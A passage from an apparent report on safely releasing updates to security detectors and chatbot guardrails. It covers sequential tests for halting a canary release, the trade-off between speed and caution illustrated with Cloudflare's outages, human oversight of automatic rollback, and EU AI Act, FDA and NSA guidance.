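After release, true labels may take weeks to arrive, so the operator needs other signals. The easiest to collect is the number of alarms, which is a reasonable check on false alarms but a poor one on misses. The earlier detector raises about 1,100 alarms a day, of which 100 are real, and chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 33. If the false positive rate doubles, the count rises by 1,000, which is obvious. Losing half of the real detections lowers the count by only 50, which is easy to mistake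 for chance.

Counts of flagged messages are also ambiguous, because a wave of real attacks raises them too. Breaking the counts down by sender or subject helps. If only flagged Adobe mail suddenly increased, for example, staff would have a specific group of messages to read.

Appeals come from people with a direct interest in correcting a mistake. But many people won't appeal, either because they don't know about the block or because rephrasing a question is quicker. Random audits cover these people. Appeals are most informative as a rate. If staff normally uphold 10 appeals per 1,000 blocks and the rate rises to 30 after an update, the update deserves a closer look even if the total number of blocks hasn't changed.

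Checking any of these signals continuously makes a chance error more likely, as repeating release tests does. If each hourly test has a 5% chance of a false halt, the chance of at least one false halt in a day is 71%.

Sequential tests avoid this. The best-known one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares an acceptable false positive rate, p₀, with an unacceptable one, p₁. The software keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. For each benign item, it multiplies the ratio by

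p₁ / p₀ if the detector flagged the item, or (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) if it didn't

and it halts the release when the ratio reaches 1/α. If the true rate is p₀, the chance of ever reaching that limit is at most α, however often the software checks.

With p₀ = 0.1% and p₁ = 1%, each false alarm multiplies the ratio by 10 and each correctly passed item multiplies it by about 0.991. With α = 1%, the limit is 100. If the true rate is 1%, the test halts the canary after roughly 400 items on average, or about an hour at 10,000 items a day. Staff would have read about four flagged items by then. The earlier rule, which required six false alarms, would have taken about an hour and a half on average.

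The ratio shrinks while the detector is working well, so this test reacts slowly to a fault that appears days later. For permanent monitoring, the software can reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False halts will then happen eventually, so the limit has to be higher. With a limit of one million, false halts are at least a million benign items apart on average, or 100 days of this canary's traffic. The test would still catch a rise to 1% in under three hours on average.

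These guarantees assume that mistakes are independent, but mistakes often aren't. If a detector misjudges a newsletter sent to 5,000 people, that one error is counted 5,000 times. Counting near-identical items once brings the calculation closer to its assumptions. Setting p₀ too low also causes false halts, so the operator should first measure the old version's rate on similar traffic.

### Speed against caution

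A canary delays protection for everyone outside it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on two quantities. Waiting t hours costs

a × h × t

where a is the number of attacks per hour that the update would stop and h is the harm from each. Releasing to everyone at once costs

c × p × b × r

where p is the chance that the update is faulty, c is the chance that the canary would reveal the fault, b is the harm per hour if everyone has the faulty version, and r is the number of hours until reversal. Waiting is better when the second product is larger. The size of the canary doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces both costs by the same share.

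Suppose a filter handles a million legitimate messages a day, and a new phishing campaign gets 10 messages an hour past it. Count one wrongly blocked message as one unit of harm and one delivered phishing message as 100. Assume that the canary always reveals the fault:

| Possible fault | Chance | Harm if everyone gets it | Expected harm | Canary needed | Harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
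| All mail blocked for 3 hours | 1% | 125,000 | 1,250 | 15 minutes | 250 |
| 1% of mail wrongly blocked for 50 hours | 5% | About 20,800 | About 1,040 | 4 hours | 4,000 |

A 15-minute canary is clearly worthwhile, but a four-hour one is worthwhile only if the campaign slows below about 2.6 messages an hour. The operator could therefore check for crashes on a small group, then release the update widely and keep watching for false alarms.

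The probabilities and harms are invented, and an operator would have to replace them with figures from its own records. Faster rollback is an easier improvement, and it makes a fast release much less dangerous. If the operator can detect and reverse the second fault in one hour instead of 50, the expected harm from that fault falls from about 1,040 to 21.

Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours to turn a confirmed threat into a new guardrail, so a four-hour canary would add 17 to 25% to that time. If most of an attack's victims come in the first day, shortening the steps before release would help more than skipping the canary.

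Urgency can lead to a bad release. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare hurried out a change to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular web framework. The change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

When a single successful attack could be disastrous, the operator can release the new version immediately, run it alongside the old one, and block whatever either flags. But this exposes every user to the new version's false alarms.

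### Which steps to leave to people

In current update loops, people mostly check incoming evidence. Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat, and experts audit the rules that CAITLYN's users share, but software does most of the rest.

The reasons for this arrangement are sound, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. It comes largely from the malware detectors that self-training ruined, and those cases don't show how many bad updates human confirmation prevents.

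The case histories suggest that software, rather than people, should halt a bad release. In Cloudflare's November outage, the company detected the problem in minutes but took two hours to diagnose it. Software can return to the last good version when errors rise, even if nobody has found the cause. Cloudflare's teams now decide in advance what counts as a failed release and how to respond. If a step fails, the software reverts the change and can call in staff.

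People still need a way to act when the automatic system is broken. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls kept some engineers from the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services and, on 7 April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff. A guardrail operator could run a similar drill by releasing a deliberately faulty version to a test group and timing the rollback.

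Full automation is hardest to justify when the problem is a slow rise in false alarms. The Gmail fault affected users for days, and at least one had to raise it in a public forum. Someone has to read complaints and have the authority to stop a release without first proving the cause.

### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a feedback loop that self-training can create. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

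The rule isn't in force yet. Under an amending regulation that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

Many of these detectors will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. For critical infrastructure, that category covers safety components, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page accordingly lists a system that looks for intrusions on an electricity grid's communication network as outside the category. A camera system that directly protects the physical site is inside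 it. A spam filter or chatbot guardrail would have to qualify as high-risk on some other ground.

Under the Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. That page still has the wording from before the 2026 regulation amended the article, so developers need to check the amended text before relying on the exemption.

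The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the same idea further for medical devices. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make agreed updates to AI software after approval without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current version is the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

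The FDA's guidance doesn't cover security detectors, but the format would suit them. An operator's plan could state in advance that the loop may retrain on new examples of known harms, name the tests each version must pass, and require a person to give separate approval for a new category of harm or a looser cut-off.

More security-focused guidance came on 22 May 2025, when the NSA (2025) announced an information sheet on AI data security, written jointly with US and allied agencies including CISA, the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate. The Australian Signals Directorate's copy (2025) lists three main risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the sheet makes 10 recommendations, mainly to government agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure.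 These are best practices, not legal requirements, and other operators can also use them as a checklist for the data that enters their retraining loop.
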